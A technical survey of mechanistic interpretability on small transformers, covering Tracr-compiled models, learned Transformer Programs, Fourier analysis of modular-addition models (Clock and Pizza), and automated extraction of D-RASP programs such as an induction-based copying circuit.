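Tracr compiles models instead of training them, so their intermediate variables are known in advance. It takes a program written in RASP and calculates the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Tracr first traces which variables depend on which and works out the values each can take. It then translates each operation separately into an MLP or an attention head, arranges these in layers, gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices. In an attention head, the QK matrix implements the select operation and the OV matrix implements the aggregate operation. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, so that after softmax the selected positions share nearly all the weight equally. Softmax can't give every position a weight of zero, so a head with nothing to select attends to the start marker. The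 models have no layer norm.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program sets a variable called is_x to 1 wherever the token is "x", then averages is_x over the current and earlier positions to get frac_prevs. The compiled model has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input, including the token's identity, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

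Their display is a row of five heatmaps of the residual stream, one for the embedding and one after each attention or MLP layer. The columns are positions in the string and the rows are named variables, with a red border around every cell that the latest layer has changed. The first attention layer and the last MLP change nothing, and are there only because the architecture requires them. Three of the rows for the input "x a c x", leaving out the start marker, end up as follows:

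| Variable | x | a | c | x | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens:x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | embedding |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | first MLP |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | second attention layer |

A reader can follow the whole computation from left to right. The attention pattern would show none of that computation, because attention is spread evenly, as in the "a b b" model.

The display is readable because the compiler gave every variable its own dimension and kept the labels. Rotating the residual stream, which Lindner and colleagues suggest as a way to hide the variables, would make a heatmap of the same 14 numbers look like noise.

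*ALTA* (2024) describes another compiler, which comes with an interpreter that runs the program symbolically. Researchers can compare the interpreter's results with those of the compiled transformer. The two sets of results should agree up to small numerical errors.

### When variables share dimensions

Compiled models use more residual stream dimensions than trained models probably would. To make theirs more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix that compresses what each layer writes and expands what each layer reads, and froze all the other weights. The training penalised wrong answers and any difference from the original model's layer outputs.

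The model that computes the fraction of x's worked essentially as well with six dimensions as with 14. In a version with eight dimensions, tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs mostly had their own dimensions, although tokens:x and is_x partly overlapped because they carry nearly the same information. The variables for the tokens a, b and c disappeared because the task never uses them. The variables for positions were in superposition, meaning that they shared dimensions and overlapped.

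A small example shows how a model can still work when its variables share dimensions, even though its activations become hard to read. Suppose three variables share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first variable is on, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so the largest result still identifies the right variable. If the first two are on together, the results are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. This second case never arises for position variables, because a token has only one position, so the overlap does little harm. But someone who plots the raw numbers sees (1, 0) for the first variable and (−0.5, 0.87) for the second, and nothing in the plot shows that these are two positions in a string. Lindner and colleagues could tell which variables were still represented only because they knew what the original 14 dimensions meant.

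Compression can also change the variables. One of the compiled models sorts numbers by calculating a target position for each and then moving it there. After compression it was still almost perfectly accurate, so its accuracy would not have revealed a change, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The compiled model stores the target position as a list with a single 1 in it, whereas the compressed model seems to store it as one number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer describe the model exactly, even though training had rewarded it for staying close to the original.

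### Recovering a program from its weights

Because the weights of a compiled model are orderly, it should be possible to recover the program from them. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code.

The decompiler reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, but 73% of its programs gave the same outputs as the original. In one case, the original took the absolute value of x, while the decompiler's version returned x if x was positive and 0 otherwise. The two operations are equivalent here because x was a count and so never negative.

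A program can reproduce a model's outputs while using variables that the model never computes, so matching outputs don't show that the two share the same variables. Thurnherr and Riesen tested 10,000 of their generated programs on 1,000 inputs each. About 60% gave the same outputs as some other program, but only about 5% were duplicates in their code.

The method is also far from practical use on language models. The decompiler has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the models it can decompile, and it learned from sparse, regular weights that look very different from trained ones. Thurnherr and Riesen warn that even when decompilation succeeds, a person may need several minutes to work out what a program of five to 12 lines does.

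### Are compiled models too tidy?

A tool that works on compiled models may depend on their tidy structure, as Lindner and colleagues point out. The models keep variables on separate, labelled dimensions, RASP's selectors are all-or-nothing, and the language has no way to make a token slightly more or less likely, which components of real language models often do. They recommend treating success on a compiled model as a minimum requirement rather than a full validation.

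The argument for such a bar is that a method that can't find a variable with its own dimension is unlikely to find one that shares its dimensions with others. The argument is persuasive for displays that use a fixed calculation, such as selector matrices and projected logits, because the calculation is the same for every model. It is weaker for methods that rely on regularities found only in trained models. Lindner and colleagues accept that such methods could fail on compiled models and still work on real ones. Conmy and colleagues (2023) used Tracr models to test an automatic method for finding circuits.

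One compromise is to keep the known program but make the weights messier. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* reports such a test, in which models decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. The researchers wrote six RASP solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting. They then used a method from Gupta and colleagues (2024) to make 100 variants of each solution, with different architectures and weights but constrained to keep the same algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

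They used these models to test a score for whether two models run the same algorithm. The score depends on how well a linear map can turn one model's internal states into another's. It is close to 1 if two models resemble each other about as much as they resemble variants of themselves. Scores were high for models built from the same solution, averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method therefore passed a harder test than a single compiled model could provide. However, the task is still tiny, and the expected results are valid only if the variants kept their algorithms, which the compressed sorting model gives reason not to assume.

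### Training models that convert to code

A model can also be trained with limits on what it can learn, so that it can always be converted into a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, gave each variable its own part of the residual stream, as Tracr does. Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. The head's selector matrix has a single 1 in every row and 0s elsewhere, so each query value matches exactly one key value, and the head copies from the nearest match. A second kind of head counts matches instead. Each MLP reads two variables and works as a lookup table.

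Choices like these have no gradient, so training starts with weighted mixtures of the options and gradually shifts the weight until one option dominates each mixture. The finished model converts directly into Python, with each selector matrix becoming a list of if-statements. Only the format of the variables is known in advance, so someone still has to work out what they mean. For example, the code may show that the first head copies a token into a variable named after that head, but not what the copy is for.

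Friedman and colleagues trained a simple model, with two layers and one head per layer, to read strings such as "a1b2b2a" and output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier in the string, here 1. The model was perfectly accurate. It is easy to see in its code that the first head copies the previous token and that an induction head in the second layer uses this copy. Researchers had previously had to find this pattern by analysing trained weights.

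Harder tasks gave mixed results. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to improve these results by letting a head blend its strict rules with continuous scores, adding position information to the counting heads, and changing how training sharpens its choices. They also retrained the original design for comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy for strings of up to eight tokens, or up to 16 for the bracket tasks.

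| Task | Friedman and colleagues | Original design, retrained by Lai-Dang and colleagues | Adaptive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.74 | 99.99 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 99.94 | 99.95 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 66.78 | 91.81 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.98 | 99.86 |
| Rank by frequency | 75.69 | 76.44 | 80.80 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.69 | 99.93 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09 | 97.98 | 98.14 |

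The largest improvement was on the double histogram, but the baseline there was far below the accuracy that Friedman and colleagues reported for the same design. The adaptive programs are consistently shorter. For frequency ranking, the length fell from 1,334 lines to 894, where a line means an active rule or operation. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) made their own version of the adaptive changes and averaged 65% on frequency ranking, compared with 82% for the original design. Their implementation may differ from the original adaptive one, but the improvement is evidently not easy to reproduce.

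Standard transformers did better than the constrained models on most of the tasks, and the gap grew to more than 50 percentage points with longer strings and larger vocabularies. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap more to training than to the restricted design, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many of the tasks that training failed to solve. The learned programs are also clumsier than human ones. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program sorts with two layers and one head, while the best learned program used three layers with eight heads each. A smaller learned sorting program, of about 300 lines, relied partly on rules of thumb. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling the first positions of the answer and to a 4 when filling later ones. On a real language task, finding names in news articles, the learned program did better than a standard transformer, with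 an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 compared with 70.5.

Sharpening can itself destroy a solution. Lee and colleagues trained a model to add one- and two-digit numbers. Partway through training, when its choices were still mixtures, the model got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program they extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right.

The Discrete Transformer of Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, produces algebra in place of lookup tables. Each variable is a single number, attention can only copy a number from one position, and each small MLP takes two numbers and returns one. After training, the researchers test whether each head looks a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. They then use symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to describe the MLPs. From a model that reports whether the last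 two bits differ, they extracted

y = x(t) + x(t−1) − 2 · x(t) · x(t−1)

This is exactly right for bits. Before algebraic simplification, the code had two heads that both copied the previous bit, and its formula was spread over coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.56.

The extracted programs were 100% accurate on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks. Accuracy was lower on the other four, including division by three (67%) and a physics task about magnetism (2%). Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules their formula search could not express. They also note that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows.

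A model's design affects which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the model normally computes a formula in an MLP. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. The extracted code describes the restricted model accurately, but it is not evidence of how an ordinary transformer would solve the task.

### Errors in readable programs

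Code that anyone can run and inspect is a very complete display, but it still leaves room for mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that per-token accuracy, the usual measure for Transformer Programs, can be misleading. Before they changed the training data, their best frequency-ranking program got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75% and 3%.

One of their histogram programs got every complete answer right on its test set. A formal verifier, which searches for inputs that break a specification, then found that the program fails on a string of seven 4s. The code shows that it counts the 4s correctly but answers six, because seven is missing from its list of possible outputs. Seven is missing because no training example had required that answer. A display of the counting head alone would not have revealed the error. Lee and colleagues retrained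 five models with more examples of large counts, and none made a mistake on any of the 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

Frequency ranking was harder to repair. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, Lee and colleagues' program should have answered 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. To find out why, they split the scores for the second place into one term per variable, much like projected logits. A head had correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, 3 would have beaten 4 by 15.9 to 15.8. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so 4 won. A larger model, trained on more data with more ties, answered 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count shifted the scores towards the wrong answer. Tracing scores this way explains individual errors, but Lee and colleagues did not recover the full ranking algorithm from either program. Each has more than 2,000 lines of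 code and 96 learned components.

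## Trained small models analysed by hand

With an ordinarily trained model, researchers have to guess the variables and then test their guesses. The best-known case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number. On a clock face, for example, three hours after ten is one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The prompt is "a b =", and the model gives its answer at the equals sign. The model has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons, a residual stream 128 numbers wide and no layer norm.

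The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised these training pairs but did badly on unseen pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

### From stripes to sines and cosines

Each prompt contains only two numbers, a and b, so one heatmap can show a quantity for every possible prompt, with a on one axis and b on the other. An ordinary attention pattern shows only one prompt at a time. Nanda and colleagues made these heatmaps for each head's attention from the equals sign to a, and for the activations of individual neurons. The heatmaps have repeating patterns because these quantities rise and fall periodically as a and b increase.

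A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a signal contains. The 113 numbers here allow 56 distinct frequencies, where frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 numbers. When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding matrix, only six frequencies had a substantial magnitude, and the rest of the model uses five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For each of these five, the embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. That pair is a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a moves it round by the angle w.

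To add two numbers, the model has to add their angles, which it can do with two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP together approximate these expressions. The last matrices then score each candidate answer c with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

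This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with frequency 1, each hour is 30 degrees. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees, and the points are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.5 · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866) · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. That point is at 30 degrees, which is one o'clock. Candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and candidate 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

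With 113 numbers, a single frequency produces near-ties. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as well as the right one, because 14 · 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn. Adding more frequencies separates them:

| Error in the answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | Frequency 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 1.30 |

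### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues first checked the weights. They found that the matrix that maps neuron activations to logits is almost entirely a sum of ten terms, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each term projects the activations onto one direction. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations.

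They then altered the model and measured its loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that use one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
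| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Together, these tests show that the model needs these variables and little else. Similar tests gave similar results for four more models trained from other random starting points, though each used a different set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simpler network without attention and traces its choice of frequencies to its random initial weights.

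The attention heatmaps for heads 1 and 3 are misleading on their own. Both show clear stripes at frequency 42, but one head attends more to a wherever the other attends less, and their OV matrices write nearly the same thing. The stripes therefore cancel when the two outputs are added, and the pair just amplifies the embeddings. The stripes in heads 0 and 2 do matter, because the attention weight is a wave that multiplies another wave of the same frequency, which gives products of the kind needed for the identities.

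Once Nanda and colleagues knew the variables, they could also follow them through training. The loss computed using only the five frequencies began to fall long before accuracy on unseen pairs improved, so the model was building its algorithm gradually while that accuracy stayed flat. Accuracy then rose suddenly as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

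The formula still doesn't describe every detail of the model's computation. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) studied the same trained model by varying one input continuously, including through values between those of real tokens. If the MLP's contribution followed the identities exactly, it would map a tiny circle of inputs to a circle. In the trained model, the result is typically an ellipse about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as it is wide, depending on the frequency. It is also mirror-reversed at between 1% and 21% of the sampled points. The model nevertheless answers all 12,769 pairs correctly. At an earlier stage of training, the amount of distortion on a pair was almost unrelated to the model's margin in favour of the right answer.

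### Clocks and pizzas

Two models can both have circles in their embeddings but use them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to be uniform. Plots of the embeddings usually show circles in both. Zhong and colleagues called adding the angles the Clock method, and argued that the models with uniform attention use another method, the Pizza.

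The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the points representing the two numbers. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer, one o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the model only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in. This requires only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily, and no multiplication. The algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10.

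The two methods give different logits for a candidate c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza logits share a factor that equals 1 for the right answer, so the Clock's logit is then the same for every pair, while the Pizza's depends on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues plotted the right answer's logit against a − b and a + b, and found a band for each difference in the model with uniform attention but not in the one with ordinary attention. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each embedding. The responses were 99% similar with uniform attention, as one would expect if the model averages its inputs, but only 33% similar with ordinary attention.

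Next, Zhong and colleagues reduced the uniform-attention model's embeddings to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the model reached only 32.8% accuracy, because it failed on pairs of inputs nearly opposite each other on the circle. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. They also trained models that mixed uniform and ordinary attention, and the results switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased.

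*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these are two distinct algorithms and describes both as versions of one procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the sets from several frequencies overlap only at the right answer. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several numbers.

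In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two models that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted each group's inputs together. A Clock should give a circle and a Pizza a filled disc, and both models gave a disc. Across hundreds of newly trained models, the neurons in the two designs also responded most strongly to very similar pairs of numbers. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

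That conclusion may be a little too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in models with ordinary attention respond directly to a + b, so the attention heads do some multiplying, and the measure based on small changes to the embeddings still separates many models of the two designs. The ablations by Nanda and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they mostly test the MLP's output, where both methods produce waves in a + b. The disagreement is about how much of the computation the attention heads have done by then, which the plots of the embeddings can't show.

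### Choosing the coordinates

A plot with a and b on its axes shows the stripes. The sines and cosines stand out only after a Fourier transform, and the Pizza's bands only after a change of axes to a − b and a + b, so researchers had to think of trying both transformations.

Modular multiplication shows how much such a choice can matter. Furuta and colleagues (2024) had found that transformers trained on this task use all frequencies, without the sparse structure found for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a model of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply modulo 113, and reordered the numbers before applying the Fourier transform. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Multiplying them directly gives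 8, which also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

| Measure | Numerical order | Ordered by exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Both columns show the same weights. Heatmaps of individual neurons look like noise in numerical order but show clean diagonal stripes when their rows and columns are ordered by the exponents. Nguyen found the same mechanism in about 80% of the models trained from different random starting points. The evidence is how well the waves fit, without ablations like those for addition, so it is less certain that the model depends on the waves.

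A Fourier transform can also be the wrong choice. For example, a one-layer transformer receives "a − b =" with numbers of up to two digits and has to output a sign, then the size of the difference. Heatmaps over a and b show that where a is larger, the logit for "+" is about 20 and the logit for "−" is close to 0. As b gets further ahead of a, the "+" logit falls in a straight line and the "−" logit rises. The sign therefore depends on the amount by which b exceeds a. A Fourier transform would spread this straight-line trend over many frequencies and make it harder to see.

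Of the model's 512 neurons, 270 have inputs with a clear linear trend in a − b. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on the sign from 98.5% to 12.7%, while zeroing the other 242 made almost no difference. However, always answering "+" would be right about half the time, so zeroing the 270 neurons must have done more than remove information about the difference. A better test replaced every neuron's input with a straight-line formula, and accuracy stayed at 97.9%. With the embeddings of both numbers set to zero, accuracy was 50.5%, the share of pairs for which "+" is correct, so the model appears to answer "+" by default. Many of the neurons also contain waves, which probably help to produce the number after the sign, but the analysis covers only the sign.

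In a model that works with symbols, the useful coordinates may be positions. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied an encoder-decoder transformer, in which an encoder reads the whole prompt and a decoder writes the answer while attending to the encoder's output. The encoder and decoder each have two layers, with eight attention heads per layer. Every prompt defines a small language. For example, a prompt might define A as red, B as blue, D as pink, and "B S D" as "pink blue pink". The model must then translate "A S B". Here S is a function that gives the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The model answered 94% of new prompts correctly.

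Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using attention patterns and each head's contribution to the logits. They found that the model computes two positions and matches them:

- In the definition, each colour attends to the symbol it came from and to the function symbol. Comparing their positions shows that the first "pink" came from the third place.
- In the question, B is in third place. Other heads pass this position on to "blue", the colour that B stands for.
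- The last head looks for a colour whose place in the question matches the place that the definition calls for, and copies it. It therefore begins with "blue".

Tang and colleagues found that this information is a position by reducing the heads' outputs to two dimensions and colouring each point by its symbol's place in the question. The colours formed separate clusters. The attention patterns alone don't show that the information is a position, and the plot wouldn't have shown it either if the researchers hadn't thought to colour the points that way.

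They then swapped the position information of the two symbols in the question. The last head's attention moved from the correct colour to the other one, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Random shuffles had no such systematic effect. Other heads do similar work, so the swap changed only some of the answers, and removing any single head hardly affects the model. A second model, with three layers in each half and four heads per layer, had much the same circuit. But the mechanism is quite narrow, since accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the function symbol from second place to first.

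*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a model that combines retrieval with arithmetic. It has two layers with one head each, and its prompts assign values to variables, then give a sum to compute. A modified induction head retrieves the values and passes them to an MLP, which adds them modulo a fixed number.

### When no variable turns up

An attention-only model can be small enough to draw almost completely and still be hard to explain. One such model has a vocabulary of five tokens, three heads and a residual stream of three numbers, and is trained to memorise a next token for each of the 25 possible pairs. Layer norm, applied straight after the embedding, makes the three numbers sum to zero and fixes the length of the vector, so each token becomes a point on a circle. A prompt is a pair of these points, and their two angles can be plotted as a single point in a square whose opposite edges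 join up. Colouring each point in the square by the model's prediction shows what the model does with every two-token prompt and with the inputs between them.

Another picture shows the unembedding. Making a vector longer scales all its logits equally, so only its direction determines which logit is highest. The possible directions in three dimensions form a sphere, which the unembedding divides into five regions, one for each output token. The model is right when the attention layer sends a pair of tokens to the region for the correct output token.

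These pictures are accurate, but they didn't reveal an algorithm. The borders on the square are intricate, and although much of their shape comes from the attention patterns, plots of the individual heads don't explain the final map. The researchers wondered whether each head memorised a share of the pairs, but the heads' separate accuracies didn't fit that explanation. Training the heads one after another, to encourage such a division, worked less well than training them together. Since the task is pure memorisation, there may be no simpler rule to find.

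Failures like this probably get published less often than successes, so the known cases may make small models look easier to understand than they are. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, for example, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved modular addition had embeddings that met a strict test for the well-known circular pattern. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other models had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. These percentages don't describe ordinary training, because the experiments varied the attention and, in some runs, the width.

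Successful analyses can also explain only some parts of a model. Tang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that could account for the behaviour, and left out the MLPs because earlier work had found them less relevant to similar tasks.

An explanation of how models solve one task may also fail on a related task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of modular addition to other mathematical operations, including combining two reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) then examined models trained the same way on reorderings and found a different mechanism, based on sets of related reorderings.

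The work is also slow. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis of a single task took significant manual effort and that larger models will need automated methods.

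## Programs extracted automatically from trained small models

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues automated much of this work. Their software takes an ordinarily trained GPT-2-style model and searches for a short program in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, that produces the same outputs. The search starts from all the variables in the exact translation of the model and deletes those that don't affect the outputs, so nobody has to guess the variables in advance. The result is usually a few lines of code, with heatmaps of the matrices and of each variable's values on a sample string.

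### Deleting what the answers don't depend on

The full translation can be millions of lines long, so the software never writes it out. It prunes the model in three stages, splitting what remains into smaller pieces each time.

1. It removes connections between whole components, such as the one from a first-layer head to a second-layer head. A head's query, key and value inputs count separately, so the software can cut one and keep the others.
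2. It expands the surviving connections into paths, such as "token, then first-layer head, then second-layer head", and prunes those.
3. It splits each head's attention scores into selectors, one for each remaining pair of query and key variables, and prunes those.

Cutting one connection in the first stage removes every line of the full program that depends on it, which keeps the later stages manageable.

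To cut a connection, the software replaces the vector passing through it with a constant, which is the same for every input and every position and so carries no information about the string. It learns the constants that disturb the model's predictions least, a technique that Li and Janson (2024) call optimal ablation. It also learns a gate θ for each connection, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of keeping it. Training adjusts the constants and gates together to minimise

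KL(original, pruned) + λ · Σ θ

The KL divergence measures how far the pruned model's next-token probabilities are from the original's, and Σ θ is the expected number of connections left. A larger λ penalises each connection more, so the program gets shorter but less faithful. The software tries many values of λ and keeps the runs that no other run beats on both length and match accuracy. Huang and colleagues then choose the shortest program that matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. During the same training, the software also learns the constants that replace layer norm's divisors.

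In the third stage, if a constant replaces the key, every position gets the same score. This doesn't affect the softmax output, so the selector can be removed. If a constant replaces the query, the score still depends on the key, so D-RASP has selectors that depend on the key alone. These can express rules such as "always favour the start marker".

Pruning shows that the remaining lines are enough to reproduce the answers, but the original model may still use the rest. Pruning could remove a backup mechanism without changing match accuracy, and the learned constants may make up for some of what the software removes.

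### Replacing trained weights with simple rules

A pruned program still contains trained matrices and MLPs. The software tries to replace them with primitives, simple operations from a library the researchers wrote. For matrices, the library includes a diagonal (attend to the same token), a shifted diagonal (attend one position back), a preference for early or late positions, and all zeros. The software tries these in a fixed order and takes the first that preserves at least 95% of the pruned program's match accuracy. Start, separator and end markers can have their own rule, since models often treat them differently from ordinary tokens.

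For MLPs, the software first tries to fit a separate small MLP for each input variable. This usually works, as 88% of the MLP operations in the published programs have a single input. It then tests simple functions, such as leaving the vector unchanged, sharpening it, or keeping only its largest entry. Sharpening raises each entry to a power and divides by the total. With a power of three, for example, entries of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.77 and 0.23. To test a function, the software applies it to recorded inputs and fits a matrix that maps the results as closely as possible to the MLP's real outputs. It then measures match accuracy with this replacement in place.

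Primitives covered 34% of the select operations in the published programs, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations, so a person has to interpret most of the operations. To make the other matrices easier to read, the software trains them towards zeros and whole numbers, stopping if match accuracy falls too far. This training uses the loss for the original task, so it could move a program towards the right answers even where the model gives wrong ones.

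An MLP without a matching primitive is displayed differently, with sample inputs beside the output tokens that each one promotes. If the MLP affects where a head attends, the display instead shows pairs of query and key variables with high or low scores. On average, these simplifications did not reduce match accuracy, which was 93% after the first stage and 95% at the end.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also put the heatmaps from *Decompiling Transformers* on an interactive web page. A visitor picks a task and then one of several pruning runs, which produced programs ranging from short ones to longer, more faithful ones. Clicking a line of code shows its matrix and its values on an example. The choice of run usually matters little. For 10 of 21 models, Huang and colleagues got the published program from every run with more than 90% match accuracy, and for 17, each run's set of pruned connections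 either contained the published set or was contained in it.

### Copying a string, heatmap by heatmap

One model with two layers and one head per layer learned to copy strings in which no number occurs twice. For example, given a start marker, the numbers 1 3 4 2 and a separator, it should write 1 3 4 2 and an end marker. The extracted program has seven lines, and primitives replaced all its matrices except one vector of constant logits.

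The first heatmap is a selector matrix that compares positions with positions. It is blank except for a bright line one step off the diagonal, where the key is the position just before the query. Applied to the example, it gives a selector with one bright cell in each row, immediately to the left of the diagonal. (The start marker has nothing before it, so it attends to itself.)

The next heatmap shows the variable that the first head produces, with a column for each position in the string and a row for each token in the vocabulary. In the column for 3, the bright cell is in the row for 1, because 1 comes just before 3 in the string. In the column for 4, it is in the row for 3. Each position now has two labelled variables, its own token and the previous token.

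The second selector matrix compares the query's own token with the key's previous token. Its bright cells lie on the diagonal, so the head attends to a position if the token before it is the same as the current token. The separator has a separate rule, which is to attend to positions whose previous token is the start marker. From the separator onwards, the second head does the following:

| Current token | Where the head attends | Next token written |
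|---|---|---|
| separator | the 1 after the start marker | 1 |
| 1 | the 3 after the earlier 1 | 3 |
| 3 | the 4 after the earlier 3 | 4 |
| 4 | the 2 after the earlier 4 | 2 |
| 2 | the separator after the earlier 2 | end marker |

The last heatmaps show how the copied token becomes an output. The projection matrix is diagonal for numbers and zero for markers, so a copied number gets a very high logit and a copied marker gets none. A small constant favours the end marker, but it affects the output only when no number has a score, as at the final 2, where the head has copied the separator. At the separator itself, attention is split evenly between the 1 and the start marker, which is recorded as its own predecessor. The projection ignores the start marker, so the model correctly begins its output with 1.

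The second head is an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in 2021 by analysing the weights of two-layer models by hand, whereas here the software extracted the whole mechanism without being directed to a particular head. The library of primitives includes diagonals and shifted diagonals, but the same diagonals appear, less cleanly, in the heatmaps Huang and colleagues made without primitives, so the library alone does not explain them.

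The program differs from the circuits that other automatic methods produce, which are diagrams of the connections that matter for a particular kind of prompt. A circuit for copying would have to connect the output to every position, because the matching number could be anywhere. The program needs only one rule for inputs of every length.

The program copies essentially all test strings correctly, but its reported match accuracy is 94%. These figures are hard to reconcile because the original model was at least 99% accurate at every length, so the program and the model must agree on nearly all strings. The measurements may come from different samples of strings.

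### When single tokens repeat

The induction rule stops working if a number can occur twice, because then there may be two matches. In a harder task, numbers can repeat but no pair of neighbouring numbers does. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from one model at two points during its training on this task.

The earlier program adds two selectors. One compares the current token with the token before each position, and the other compares the previous token with the token two places before each position. Suppose the string is 1 2 1 3 and the model has already copied 1 2 1. The first selector matches every position that follows a 1, including the 2 and the 3. The second matches only the 3, which comes two places after a 2. The 3 has the highest total, so the model writes it.

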